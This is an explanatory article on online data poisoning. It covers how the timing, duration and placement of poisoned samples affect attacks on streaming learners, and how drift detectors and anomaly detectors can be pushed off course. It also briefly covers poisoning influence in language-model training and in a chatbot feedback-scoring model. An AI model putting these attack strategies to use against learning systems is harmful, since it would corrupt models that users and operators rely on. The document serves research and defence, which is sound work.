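# Time limits in online data poisoning: how an attack's duration affects its success and its detection

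## What changes when a learner sees each sample only once?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a poisoned spam filter might let certain advertisements through or hide a competitor's mail. Most research on such attacks assumes a fixed dataset, which the attacker corrupts before training begins. But many models in use keep training on new data that arrives every week, day or second, so an attacker has to act while the data is still arriving.

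Attackers do try to poison spam filters. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described how advanced spammer groups report large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", hoping that the filter will learn from the false reports. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The sections below often use the example of an imaginary spam filter that updates itself every day from new mail and user reports.

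*Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes offline, or batch, training as fitting a model to an entire data set at once and then deploying it with few or no later updates. Training usually shuffles the data and passes over it several times, so a poisoned sample's position in the data set hardly matters. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the open-source filter SpamBayes in this setting by adding spam messages full of ordinary English words to a training set of 10,000 emails. About 100 of these messages, 1% of the set, made the filter treat so much legitimate mail as suspect that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. SpamBayes scores a word by counting the spam and legitimate messages that contain it, so the order of the messages does not affect the score.

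An online learner updates itself as each new sample or small batch arrives, normally without revisiting old ones. Sometimes the application requires this. *OFF-Set* (2013) describes a system that recommends advertisements in campaigns that may last only a few hours. Each sample changes the model's parameters once, and the change depends only on that sample. Other systems fall between the two extremes. In *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018), data arrives in batches of, for example, a day or four hours, and the model from the previous batch makes predictions for the current one. The imaginary spam filter works much like this.

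When a learner sees each sample only once, an attacker can't revise a sample after it has passed, so a badly chosen one is wasted. According to *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), the attacker also has to predict future data and future states of the model, including the effect of its own interference. But Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that an attacker on a stream can observe the effect of earlier poison and choose the next piece accordingly. They consider this a reason to fear online poisoning more than batch poisoning.

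### Two update rules

The standard online learner in this literature uses online gradient descent. Write w(t) for the model's parameters at step t, and (x(t), y(t)) for the sample that arrives then, where x is the input (the words of an email) and y the label (spam or not). The rule is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) · ∇ℓ(w(t); x(t), y(t)).

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on this sample, and ∇ℓ is its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learner steps in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η(t) sets how far one sample moves the model. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) adds a second term, a regulariser, which pulls the parameters towards zero.

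A simpler learner tracks an average. It might record the typical length of an email, or the centre of normal network traffic:

m(t+1) = (1−η)m(t) + ηx(t).

The new average is 1−η times the old average plus η times the newest sample. This is a special case of gradient descent, in which the loss is half the squared distance between m and x. The gradient is then m − x, and a step of size η against it gives the same formula.

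The order of the samples now matters. If the average starts at 0 and η is 0.1, a single sample of 1 moves the average to 0.1, and fifty samples of 0 then bring it down to about 0.0005. If the 1 had come after the fifty zeros, the average would have ended at 0.1. An ordinary mean of the 51 numbers is the same in either order.

The reason is that a sample's weight fades by a factor of 1−η at every later step. After k further samples it is η(1−η)^k. Luxenberg and Boyd (2024), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*, describe the fading by its half-life, the number of steps after which a weight has halved:

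H = −log 2 / log(1−η).

Another measure is the memory length, which is roughly how many recent samples still influence the model. For the exponential average it is 1/η. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), which comes from a different field, calls the same idea the "effective window". In total weight, the learner behaves as if it remembered that many recent steps equally. With η = 0.01 the memory length is 100 samples and the half-life is about 69. With η = 0.001 they are 1,000 and about 693. Older samples still have some influence, because the latest 1/η samples carry only about 63% of the weight.

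Memory length is exact for the average but a rougher guide for other learners. In Wang and Chaudhuri's derivation for logistic regression, a common method for sorting things into two classes, an old sample's influence shrinks at a rate that depends on η, the regulariser and the later samples.

The learning rate can also change over time. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that raises an alarm when a new point lies too far from the mean of past data. If the detector averages over all past data, the nth sample has a learning rate of 1/n. All samples then keep equal weight, and each new one moves the mean less than the one before. If n is held fixed instead, the same formula becomes the exponential average with η = 1/n, and the learner stays as easy to move as it was at the start. The best time to attack therefore differs between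 the two cases.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Wang and Chaudhuri distinguished two kinds of attacker by their aims. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, which suits a case where engineers train a model on a stream and then deploy it. A fully-online attacker cares about the model's behaviour throughout the stream, because the model makes decisions as it learns, as in their example of a tool that predicts stock prices. If f(w) measures the harm done by a model w and the stream has T steps, the semi-online attacker maximises f(w(T)) and the fully-online attacker maximises the sum of f(w(t)) over all t. Both know the whole stream in advance, including its order.

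A year later, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) kept both names but changed the meaning of "fully-online". Its fully-online attacker sees only the data up to the present and can add poison only at positions fixed beforehand. A result about "fully-online" attacks in one paper therefore does not apply to those in the other.

| Attacker | Knows | Can poison | Wants |
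|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-online (both papers) | the whole stream | a limited number of samples, anywhere | a bad final model |
| Fully-online, Wang and Chaudhuri | the whole stream | a limited number of samples, anywhere | harm summed over the stream |
| Fully-online, Wang and colleagues | the stream so far | fixed positions only | high loss on clean samples throughout |
| Online, Zhang and colleagues | the stream so far | every sample, at a price for each change | a bad model at each step, cheaply |

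All four attackers know how the learner works. This is a normal assumption in security research, where a defence that depends on secrecy is considered weak. Kloft and Laskov add a practical reason: someone who can listen to the same network traffic as the detector can build nearly the same model. Neither argument justifies assuming that the attacker also knows future samples. An attacker who knows the whole stream is best treated as a worst case, which shows how much damage an attack could do. Zhang and colleagues call such an attacker "clairvoyant" and compare more realistic attackers with it.

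### Putting dates on an attack

To say that an attack is fast or slow, one needs a way to measure it. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, give every sample a "birth date", the time at which it became available for collection, and define two quantities. Attack duration is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the first poisoned sample appeared. They count both ends, so each formula has a +1:

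duration = (last poisoned date) − (first poisoned date) + 1

earliness = (end of collection) − (first poisoned date) + 1

Suppose that spammers send false reports to the filter from 10 June to 14 June, and that the engineers freeze a version of the filter with data up to 30 June. The attack has a duration of 5 days and an earliness of 21 days. For a version with data up to 31 July, the duration is still 5 days but the earliness is 52. Neither number depends on the amount of poison. Two false reports, one on 10 June and one on 14 June, would give the same figures as two million. Wang and Feizi intended this, because an attacker with many fake accounts can easily send more samples but cannot start the attack in the past. Their defence assumes that the attacker can choose when to act but cannot directly control the samples' dates.

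Memory length is measured in samples, so the number of days it covers depends on how quickly data arrives. If the filter keeps an exponential average with η = 0.001 and receives 200 messages a day, its memory length of 1,000 samples covers five days of mail. Between 14 June and 30 June, the day that matters, it receives 3,200 more messages. If all of them are clean, about 4% of the displacement from the five-day attack (the distance between the poisoned model and the one that clean data alone would have produced) remains on 30 June. At 20 messages a day, about 73% would remain.

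### Honest change and dishonest change

A learner that never forgot would be harder to manipulate, but some learners are built to forget so that they can adapt to concept drift, which is non-malicious change over time in the data or in what it means. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists fraud detection, network intrusion and health monitoring among the fields where drift occurs. A patient's readings, for instance, change with age and habits. *CaDrift* (2026) separates real drift, in which the probability of a label for a given input changes, from virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. A spam filter encounters real drift if users begin to welcome a newsletter they used to report, while a flood of shopping receipts in December is virtual drift.

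Drift also happens at different speeds. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish sudden drift; incremental drift, which passes through a series of intermediate stages; and gradual drift, in which samples alternate between the old pattern and the new until the new one takes over. Security researchers use "gradual" differently. Their gradual or "boiling frog" attack, in which the poison grows in steps too small to look abnormal, resembles incremental drift.

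Kloft and Laskov describe a tradeoff in how much memory a learner has. With unlimited memory, the number of poisoned points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the displacement they want, but the learner also adapts poorly to legitimate change. A learner with limited memory adapts more easily to both legitimate change and poisoning, so without further safeguards, the number of points needed grows only in proportion to the displacement.

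Korycki and Krawczyk describe how an attacker can exploit a drift detector, a program that monitors the data for change and triggers the learner to adapt. Typically, the detector first issues a warning, and the system starts storing recent samples and training a replacement model on them. If the change continues, the detector signals drift and the system switches to the replacement. An attacker can trigger this sequence when there is no real drift by feeding in a coherent false pattern, so that the system installs a model trained on poisoned samples. During a real drift, the attacker can slow adaptation by sending samples that contradict the change.

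It may be impossible in some cases to tell poisoning from a legitimate change in the data. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) analysed models that learn a sequence of tasks without access to earlier data. They considered a large family of defences that limit how far each new task can move the model. If the attacker poisons a constant fraction of the tasks and shifts the data in a consistent direction, no defence in this family can guarantee that the model converges to a good solution on every problem, even when each shift is limited in size. The poison looks statistically the same as a legitimate change of task. This does not mean that every such attack succeeds, and Hu and Duan prove a guarantee against attackers who poison only a fixed number of tasks.

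### What a defender can watch

A defender can examine each sample as it arrives. Nelson and colleagues tested the effect of each email on training and refused to train on those with a large negative impact. Other filters reject any input too far from the normal range. These checks work against crude poison, but an attacker can get one sample after another through by keeping each just inside the limit.

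The defender can also check whether recent samples, as a group, differ from older ones. ADWIN, a widely used drift detector that Korycki and Krawczyk describe, compares the averages of an older and a newer window and signals drift when they differ by more than a threshold. This can reveal an attack made of many small steps that each look acceptable, but ADWIN also responds to drift that no attacker caused.

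Finally, defenders can monitor the model's accuracy. Some drift detectors raise an alarm when errors become more frequent or closer together, but the alarm does not necessarily coincide with the poisoned samples. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of attacks on networks of connected devices, such a detector's alarms showed no clear overlap with the samples whose labels the attacker had flipped. When the labels come from users, the predictions of a filter that has learned from false reports will match the next false reports, so its measured accuracy may look fine. Bursztein recommends testing each new model on a fixed, curated set of examples before release, which avoids that problem, although the set becomes outdated as honest mail changes.

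The learner's fading memory favours a fast attack, because early poison loses its force while the attacker is still adding more. Checks for large jumps favour a slow attack, at least until the small steps add up to a visible change. Whether an online attack must finish within a window, as is often claimed, and how long that window lasts depend on the learning rate, the attacker's aim and who is monitoring what.

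## How does an attacker choose when to poison?

Suppose a spammer can alter 40 of the next 400 messages that reach the imaginary spam filter. There are about 10^55 ways to choose the 40, and because each message updates the filter only once, some choices do much more damage than others. The problem is easiest to analyse if the attacker knows all 400 messages in advance. Real spammers don't, but this worst case shows where in a stream a learner is most exposed.

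Wang and Chaudhuri wrote the attacker's choice as an optimisation problem. The attacker can change at most K of the T samples in the clean stream, and tries to maximise the harm f, either from the final model (semi-online) or summed over the stream (fully-online). In both cases the learner's update rule produces each model from the previous one, so the attacker can influence the model only through the data. The learner also forces each input feature into the range −1 to 1, so that a single enormous sample cannot decide the outcome.

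In their experiments, harm is the classifier's error rate. An error rate changes in jumps, which gives a step-by-step search no direction to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth loss. But when maximising that loss, the search could get stuck at a model that gives every input the same label. To avoid this, they reversed every label in a validation set and searched for the poison that makes the model fit the reversed labels best.

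### Why a sample's position matters

To find how much sample i affects the final model, one can follow its effect forward. The sample changes the next model, which changes the one after it, and so on to the end of the stream. The chain rule of calculus multiplies these effects together:

∂f/∂x(i) = ∂f/∂w(T) · ∂w(T)/∂w(T−1) · … · ∂w(i+2)/∂w(i+1) · ∂w(i+1)/∂x(i).

The rightmost factor is the sample's immediate effect on the model, which is proportional to the learning rate η(i). Each factor ∂w(s+1)/∂w(s) determines how much of an existing displacement remains after one later update. For gradient descent it equals I − η(s)H(s), where I is the identity matrix and H(s) is the curvature of the loss at step s, including the regulariser. Where the curvature is high, a later sample removes most of the displacement. The first sample's effect is multiplied by almost T of these factors, and the last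 sample's effect by none. Because neighbouring samples share most of their factors, an attacker can compute the gradients for the whole stream in a single backward pass.

For the learner that tracks an average, each surviving part is simply 1 − η(s), so the weight of sample i in the final average is

η(i) · (1 − η(i+1)) · (1 − η(i+2)) · … · (1 − η(T)).

Later updates reduce the effect of early samples, but if the learning rate falls over time, early samples also have a larger effect to begin with. Which of these matters more depends on the learning rate schedule. Wang and Chaudhuri tested a constant rate, a slow decay proportional to 1/√t and a fast decay proportional to 1/t. The table applies the rates they used for images of handwritten digits to a simple average of 400 samples. They did not measure these figures, which are calculated for a simpler learner than theirs.

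| Schedule | Learning rate at step t | Weight of the first 40 samples | Weight of the last 40 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.005 | 3% | 18% |
| Slow decay | 0.1/√t | 4% | 19% |
| Fast decay | 0.25/t | 38% | 3% |

The remaining weight belongs to the samples in between and to the model's starting value. With a constant or slowly falling rate, 40 poisoned samples shift the final average far more at the end of the stream than at the start. With fast decay, the attacker does better at the start, and the damage is greater because the first 40 samples carry twice the weight that the last 40 carry under the other schedules. The size of the rate matters as well as its shape, since every position would count equally at exactly 1/t.

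An attacker who wants harm throughout the stream has another reason to start early, because an early sample affects every later model. With the constant rate of 0.005, a sample's weights in all later models add up to 0.87 for the first sample, 0.63 for a sample halfway through and 0.005 for the last. If the stream lasts for many memory lengths, however, the first sample loses most of its advantage over one from the middle, because the learner forgets both long before the end.

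### Three ways to search a stream

Trying every set of K positions is infeasible, so Wang and Chaudhuri designed three shortcuts. The incremental attack computes the gradient for every sample, adjusts the sample with the largest gradient, and repeats until it has changed K samples. It can place poison anywhere, but it is slow and can end with a mediocre solution. The interval attack poisons K consecutive samples, trying different points in the stream and keeping the best. The teach-and-reinforce attack uses some of its poison on the very first samples to mislead the model, then spaces the rest evenly to keep the model from recovering.

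They ran these attacks on four data sets: artificial points from two clusters, images of the digits 1 and 7, images of sandals and boots, and Spambase, a standard collection of emails. Each stream had 400 samples, and the learner started from a logistic-regression model already trained on separate clean data. They chose learning rates so that the learner classified more than 90% of test cases correctly without poison, and averaged the results over eight runs. For comparison, they tried simple label flipping and an attack designed for fixed data sets, with its poison placed at random positions in the stream.

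The positions the searches found agree with the weights in the table. When the aim was to damage the final model, the incremental and interval attacks put most of their poison at the end when the rate was constant or decayed slowly, and at the start when it decayed fast. When the aim was to do harm throughout the stream, the interval attack always put its poison at the start. The incremental attack did too for the artificial points and the emails, but it spread its poison more widely over the image streams when the rate was constant or decayed slowly.

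The incremental and interval attacks were generally the most effective against the final model, and teach-and-reinforce was the most effective over the whole stream. The best online attack did more damage than either baseline, so knowing the order of the data helped the attacker. The online attacks were much less effective on the artificial points than on the other data.

All three attacks worked better under fast decay than under the other schedules. Wang and Chaudhuri conjectured that a learner is vulnerable when its model depends heavily on a few samples, and the 38% in the table illustrates this. They suggested using the average of many recent models instead of the latest one, but did not test this.

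These streams were short. At a constant rate of 0.005, the averaging learner has a memory length of 200 samples, or half the stream, whereas a spam filter may run for thousands of memory lengths. Fast decay is most dangerous just after engineers start the learner or reset its learning rate. By the 10,000th message, a rate of 0.25/t has fallen to 0.000025, and a spammer who arrives then can hardly move the filter.

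### Position in larger models

The same chain of factors appears in research on how training data affects language models, which often see each piece of text only once. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimated how the final model would change if one piece of text were removed from the training step where it appeared. They trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. Text had high influence for a very short period at the start of training, low influence for a long stretch after that, and gradually more towards the end. In a related test, choosing good training text only at the start, for less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout.

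An example's influence depends on what follows it, which is one reason neither "poison early" nor "poison late" describes this pattern well. If a model is trained on a text about quantum computing early and many similar texts later, the later ones teach much the same thing and the first matters less. The influence of a poisoned example with few similar texts after it might therefore last longer than the learning rate alone would suggest, although the experiment measured ordinary text, not deliberate poison.

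The effect of a training example can also change direction during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), removing a "dog" example around step 3,000 most harmed a network's learning of "cat", while the measured influence implied that removing it around step 6,000 would help the most. An attacker who followed a fixed timing rule could therefore improve the model by mistake.

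### Planning without seeing the future

Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who cannot see future samples and does not even know the distribution they come from. They treated the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle through unpredictable winds. The state is the current model together with the sample that has just arrived. The action is the altered sample that the attacker passes to the learner in its place. Each step has a running cost:

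cost = λ × (how far the model is from what the attacker wants) + (how much the attacker changed the sample).

λ sets how much the attacker cares about the model compared with the effort or risk of changing data. The attacker tries to minimise the total penalty over an endless stream, with later penalties discounted by a factor γ per step. Zhang and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so a penalty 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as one today. The discount acts as a soft deadline, because a smaller γ describes an attacker who needs results sooner.

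Researchers built two attackers. The planning attacker estimates the distribution of the data from the samples seen so far, simulates one possible future, and works out the best series of changes for the next h steps. It makes only the first change, then observes the new state and plans again. The learned attacker uses reinforcement learning, which means it trains by trial and error, on a simulated stream before the attack. This gives it a policy, a fixed rule that turns any state into an action. The learned attacker does not need a formula for the victim's update rule.

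Zhang and colleagues compared both with a greedy attacker, who minimises only the cost of the current step, and with the clairvoyant attacker, who knows the whole stream. In their first test, the victim was a clustering program tracking the centres of two groups of numbers, whose true centres were −1 and +1. The program started with estimates of −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to drive them outwards to −3 and +3. After 500 steps the total costs were:

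| Attacker | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Learned policy | 1,267 |
| Planning, 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The planning attacker did less than 1% worse than it would have done had it known the future. The greedy attacker, which didn't look ahead, did much worse. It changed each sample only slightly, because the benefit of a large change never outweighed the penalty within one step, and so it never moved the centres near its target. The planning and learned attackers made large changes at the beginning, which pushed the centres quickly towards the target, and then needed only small changes to hold them there.

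The same pattern appeared in ten tests on real data, five with logistic regression and five with clustering, each lasting 300 steps. The planning attacker matched the clairvoyant one in all seven tests in which it looked 80 steps ahead. In the other three, it looked only 20 steps ahead to save computing time, and the learned policy did better. With a learning rate of 0.01, an averaging learner has a memory length of 100 samples, so a 20-step plan leaves out most of the period in which a poisoned sample would still affect the learner.

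This strategy is risky for an attacker who might be interrupted. In four of the five logistic-regression tests, the total cost rose steeply for about 50 steps, until it exceeded the cost of not attacking. The benefit came only afterwards. If the engineers had restored a clean model at step 50, the attacker would have been better off doing nothing. An attacker who expected this could plan for a shorter horizon, but would then have less reason to make the large early changes that worked well here.

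The attacker also needs time to plan. Zhang and colleagues allowed the planning attacker 24 hours of computing for 300 steps, or nearly five minutes per sample on a desktop processor of the time. An attacker with a learned policy does most of this computing before the attack, which matters if samples arrive every second.

They also proved a limit on how much an attacker loses by using an estimated distribution in place of the true one. If ε measures the total difference between the two distributions and C is the highest possible cost of a step, the loss is at most

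γCε / (1−γ)².

The attacker's estimate improves with more samples, and if the set of possible samples is finite, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations. With γ = 0.99, however, the bound is 9,900 × C × ε, while the total cost can never exceed 100 × C, so the bound is uninformative until ε falls to about 1%. For a stream that draws on just 100 distinct samples, the formula requires about 1.4 million observations to ensure, with 95% confidence, that ε is that small. In the tests on real data, the attackers started with 1,000. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the theorem that an attacker doesn't need to know future samples, but only for simple learners and an attacker who can alter every sample.

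### What a weak attack achieves if it never stops

*Attacks on Online Learners* studies where a learner ends up when an attacker alters its training labels. A "teacher" supplies correct labels, and the attacker moves each one towards the label it wants before the learner, called the "student", trains on it. Let a be the fraction of the way the attacker moves each label, so that a = 0 leaves the label correct and a = 1 replaces it completely. Let d be how far the student has moved from the teacher towards the attacker's target, where 0 means that it agrees with the teacher and 1 means that it has learned the target.

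For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the long-run result is easy to derive. If the attacker keeps a constant, the student eventually learns exactly the labels it receives, so d = a. At that point the cost of each step is proportional to

C·a² + (1 − a)²,

where C is the price of changing labels and the second term is the penalty for falling short of the target. The best choice is a = 1/(C+1), and therefore d = 1/(C+1) as well. When changing labels is cheap, the student ends up close to the target, and when it is expensive, the student stays close to the truth.

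The accuracy can fall abruptly, however. If the attacker wants every answer reversed, the student's parameters are (1 − 2d) times the teacher's. When d rises past 0.5, this multiplier turns negative and the student goes from getting every answer right to getting every answer wrong. This happens at C = 1, so a small increase in attack strength (the inverse of C) can take the accuracy from 100% to 0%. With small batches, the student fluctuates around its long-run position, so the drop is less abrupt.

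Simulations and tests on real images showed similar behaviour. The image tasks were telling the digit 1 from 7 and cats from dogs. The learners ranged from logistic regression to large image networks in which only the last layer kept learning, and the accuracy of all of them collapsed once the attack passed a critical strength. Most results were averages over ten streams of 100,000 batches each, so they describe long-running attacks.

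For a weak attack, extra time soon stops helping. If an attacker starts shifting the labels of the averaging learner by a constant amount, the learner covers 63% of the distance to its new resting point in one memory length and about 95% in three. After that, continuing the same attack only keeps it there. Suppose an attacker reverses 20% of the labels, chosen at random, and cannot push a label further than a full reversal. In the linear model with large batches, d then settles at 0.2, however long the attack continues. To pass 0.5, the attacker would have to reverse more than half of the labels. This calculation covers only attacks on labels. An attacker who can also choose the inputs may need fewer samples, and the next section discusses how many.

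A weak attack can still be worth continuing. At d = 0.4 the idealised student is close to collapse but makes no mistakes, so a defender who checks only its accuracy has no reason for alarm. An attacker might use this to prepare a sudden failure. But if the attacker stops, clean data gradually moves the student away from collapse.

The analysis also found that a greedy attacker does almost as well as a clairvoyant one. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but they used "greedy" to mean an attacker that gives no extra weight to the future. The greedy attacker in the teacher-student analysis also looks only one step ahead, but it multiplies the value of the student's next position by a number tuned in advance. For the linear student, the best number is about D/η, where D is the number of input features. This is also roughly the number of steps the student takes to forget, and it was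 50 in the simulations. An attacker that knows how long its poison will last therefore doesn't need a detailed plan.

All these results concern the long run, and they leave out defences and attackers with deadlines. For complex networks, even reaching the long run may be difficult, because the attack slows the student's learning.

### Limits that no timing can beat

Researchers have since looked for guarantees against attackers who adapt as they go. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers a stream in which each sample has a fixed chance of being poisoned, so the attacker can't choose when to act. The attacker sees the model at every step and chooses the poison that causes the most harm on average over an endless stream.

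The method assigns a score to every possible model. For each model and each permitted poison, it adds the harm at the present step to the expected change in score by the next step. The largest value of this sum is an upper limit on the average harm, because over a long run the rises and falls in the score cancel out, leaving only the harm. Any scoring rule gives a valid limit, so the defender can search for the rule that gives the lowest one.

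Bose and colleagues calculated such limits for learners that track an average and for linear classifiers. They attacked classifiers on three sets of images, poisoning 1% to 5% of samples, and none of the attacks they tried exceeded the limit. They also tested a simple model that scores how helpful a chatbot's answers are, because companies train chatbots partly on feedback from users they cannot vet. This model was much more vulnerable to poisoning when its learning rate and regulariser were poorly chosen.

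For learners like these, a patient attacker cannot raise the average harm above the limit, however it adapts. But the limit applies only to the long-run average, so a short burst of poison could do more harm than that on a particular day, which might be enough for a spammer with one campaign to send.

Hu and Duan proved a limit on the error that an attacker can cause by poisoning a fixed number of tasks, K, out of T. The limit applies to linear regression with sufficiently informative clean tasks, when the defence compares consecutive updates and discards suspicious ones. The attacker's part of the limit is proportional to K²/T, so doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples it and doubling the length of the stream halves it. If the attacker stops poisoning, this part shrinks as clean tasks accumulate, so the attacker has to keep poisoning to preserve the effect.

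### Waiting for a good moment

An attacker with a small budget may gain more by waiting for the right sample than by following a schedule. In *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Telikani and Gandomi (2026) studied attacks on contextual bandits, which are programs that choose an option, such as which film to recommend, and learn from the response. The attacker can see and alter the information the program uses to choose. It can also see the choices, but not the responses or the program's internal workings.

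The attacker first watches for a while and builds an imitation of the victim. Because the victim keeps learning, the attacker has to rebuild the imitation regularly from recent observations. The attacker then scores each round by how likely an attack is to succeed, how much damage it would do and how likely it is to escape the victim's defences. It attacks only if the score is high enough relative to earlier rounds.

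The threshold depends on the time left. With b attacks and R rounds remaining, the attacker poisons a round if its score falls in the top b/R of past scores. With 20 attacks and 200 rounds left, it waits for a round in the top 10%. If it still has 20 attacks with only 50 rounds left, it accepts a round in the top 40%. The attacker becomes less selective as the deadline approaches because any attacks left unused are wasted. In tests with three real data sets and five kinds of victim, the full method caused 2.8 times as much cumulative loss as earlier attack methods. This figure reflects the whole method, including how it designs each change, so it does not isolate the effect of timing.

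### When the window is a fraction of a second

Some systems rely on such recent data that the attacker has little choice of timing. Data-driven predictive control steers a machine without a physical model of it. The controller plans the machine's next movements from stored records of its past behavior and its latest sensor readings. In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who makes small changes to the latest readings. This is a borderline case of data poisoning, because the readings affect the controller's plans but do not permanently change a model.

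The attacker looks for false readings that will make the controller's best plan a bad one, which means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Yu and colleagues simplified this by calculating how the plan responds to very small changes in the readings. On a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, an attacker who knew all the controller's settings used this method to cause an error in the flight path more than ten times as large as random changes did.

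The controller made a new plan every ten steps, using the last six readings, which were taken 0.04 seconds apart. A false reading therefore affected the plan only if it fell within about a quarter of a second before the plan was made. A reading has its full effect while it is inside this window and no direct effect afterward, whereas a sample in an averaging learner loses influence gradually. But the drone may already be off course when the false reading leaves the window, so the damage can continue after that.

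False data in the stored records does not expire in this way. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, proved that a defender cannot detect this kind of poisoning from the data set alone. Their proposed controller starts with only the records known to be protected, takes new measurements while it operates, and uses them to reconstruct the other records. Under certain conditions it recovers full performance in a finite time, so even an attacker who poisoned the records long before the machine started can benefit only until then.

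## How many poisoned samples does it take to move a learner?

An attacker who alters only labels soon reaches a limit, because a label can at most be reversed. If the attacker also chooses the inputs, they can keep moving the learner by placing each poisoned sample a little further out than the last. A defender can limit how far each sample moves the learner by rejecting extreme inputs, but many small movements may still add up to the change the attacker wants, in which case the filter only delays the attack.

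### A detector that follows its own average

Kloft and Laskov calculated how many samples an attacker needs to poison an anomaly detector that compares each new point with the mean of past data. The detector draws a ball of radius r around the mean, c. It accepts a point inside the ball as normal and includes it in the mean. A point outside the ball triggers an alarm and is left out of the mean. The radius stays fixed because operators usually tune it by hand, and a radius fitted to the data would give attackers something else to poison. Engineers have used detectors of this type to look for network intrusions and analyse vibration in jet engines.

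The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular input A, such as a web request that exploits a flaw in a server. A lies outside the ball, so the attacker first sends points that the detector accepts, which move the ball until it includes A. The attacker's progress is the relative displacement D, the distance the mean has moved towards A divided by the ball's radius r. If A lies 0.2 radii beyond the edge, the attacker needs D = 0.2.

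Suppose that a new sample has a weight of 1/n in the mean. If the sample lies at c + b, the new mean is

(1 − 1/n)·c + (1/n)·(c + b) = c + b/n.

The detector accepts the sample only if b is no longer than r. Within that limit, the mean moves furthest towards A when b points straight at A and has length r. This puts the sample on the edge of the ball and moves the mean by r/n. The ball moves too, so the next sample can lie slightly further towards A.

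Against a detector that keeps a simple average, taking the best single step every time is also the best plan for the whole attack. An attacker who considered only the next step did badly in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but that attacker faced a higher penalty for larger changes, whereas here every point inside the ball carries the same penalty.

### The price of distance

If the detector has unlimited memory and starts with n clean points, the kth poisoned sample has a weight of 1/(n+k). The steps shrink as data accumulates, and after i poisoned samples the displacement is

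D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Turned around, this means that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) samples, a number that grows exponentially with D.

Now suppose that the detector holds n fixed, which makes it an exponential average with a learning rate of 1/n. Kloft and Laskov call this rule "average-out", because each update in effect removes a point at the current mean to make room for the new one. Every step then has the same size, and D = i/n. For n = 1,000, the attacker needs about this many samples:

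| Displacement | Unlimited memory | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Forgetting does not help the fixed-window detector here, because the attacker supplies every new sample and nothing pulls the mean back. With unlimited memory, moving the mean from two radii to three takes about 12,700 samples. For a target near the edge of the ball, though, the two detectors are almost equally easy to move. Moving the mean 0.1 radii takes about 105 samples with unlimited memory and 100 with a fixed window.

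The exponential result came first. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, trace the analysis of this detector to work by Nelson in 2005 and by Nelson and Joseph in 2006. Kloft and Laskov knew of no other work on the security of anomaly detectors when they wrote *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010). They called the exponential result "surprisingly optimistic", but considered unlimited memory unrealistic for a detector that has to adapt to change.

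### Fewer updates, more poison

The figures in the table assume that the detector updates after every sample. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, considered a detector with unlimited memory that retrains in T rounds, much as the imaginary spam filter updates once a day. The ball stays still between rounds, so the attacker has to fit all the poison for one round inside the same ball. The minimum number of samples becomes

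n · [(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1].

One round can never move the mean by a full radius, however much poison the attacker sends, so a displacement of D radii takes more than D rounds. For n = 1,000, the formula gives:

| Rounds of retraining | 1 radius | 2 radii | 3 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,052 | 11,860 | 96,656 |
| 10 | 1,868 | 8,313 | 34,401 |
| 30 | 1,765 | 6,923 | 22,590 |

If the detector retrains daily, moving it three radii in five days takes more than four times as much poison as moving it that far in thirty days. An attacker can therefore move the detector faster by adding more poisoned samples, but there is a limit to how much faster.

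The attacker also has to choose how many poisoned samples to send in each round. Nelson showed that finding the best division is equivalent to a puzzle about stacking blocks so that they reach as far as possible over an edge. In the best solution, the total amount of data grows by the same factor every round. To move the mean two radii in five rounds, the attacker would send about 667 samples, then 1,111, 1,852, 3,086 and 5,144. The later rounds need more because the attacker's earlier samples make the mean harder to move. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that such steep growth might attract attention.

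Nelson acknowledged that the model unrealistically assumes the attacker controls all the data during the attack. It also lacks a realistic rule for retraining.

### Choosing what to forget

A detector with a fixed window can store its points and decide which one to discard when a new one arrives. On average, discarding a random point gives the same result as average-out. Discarding the oldest point is no safer, because the attacker knows which point will be discarded.

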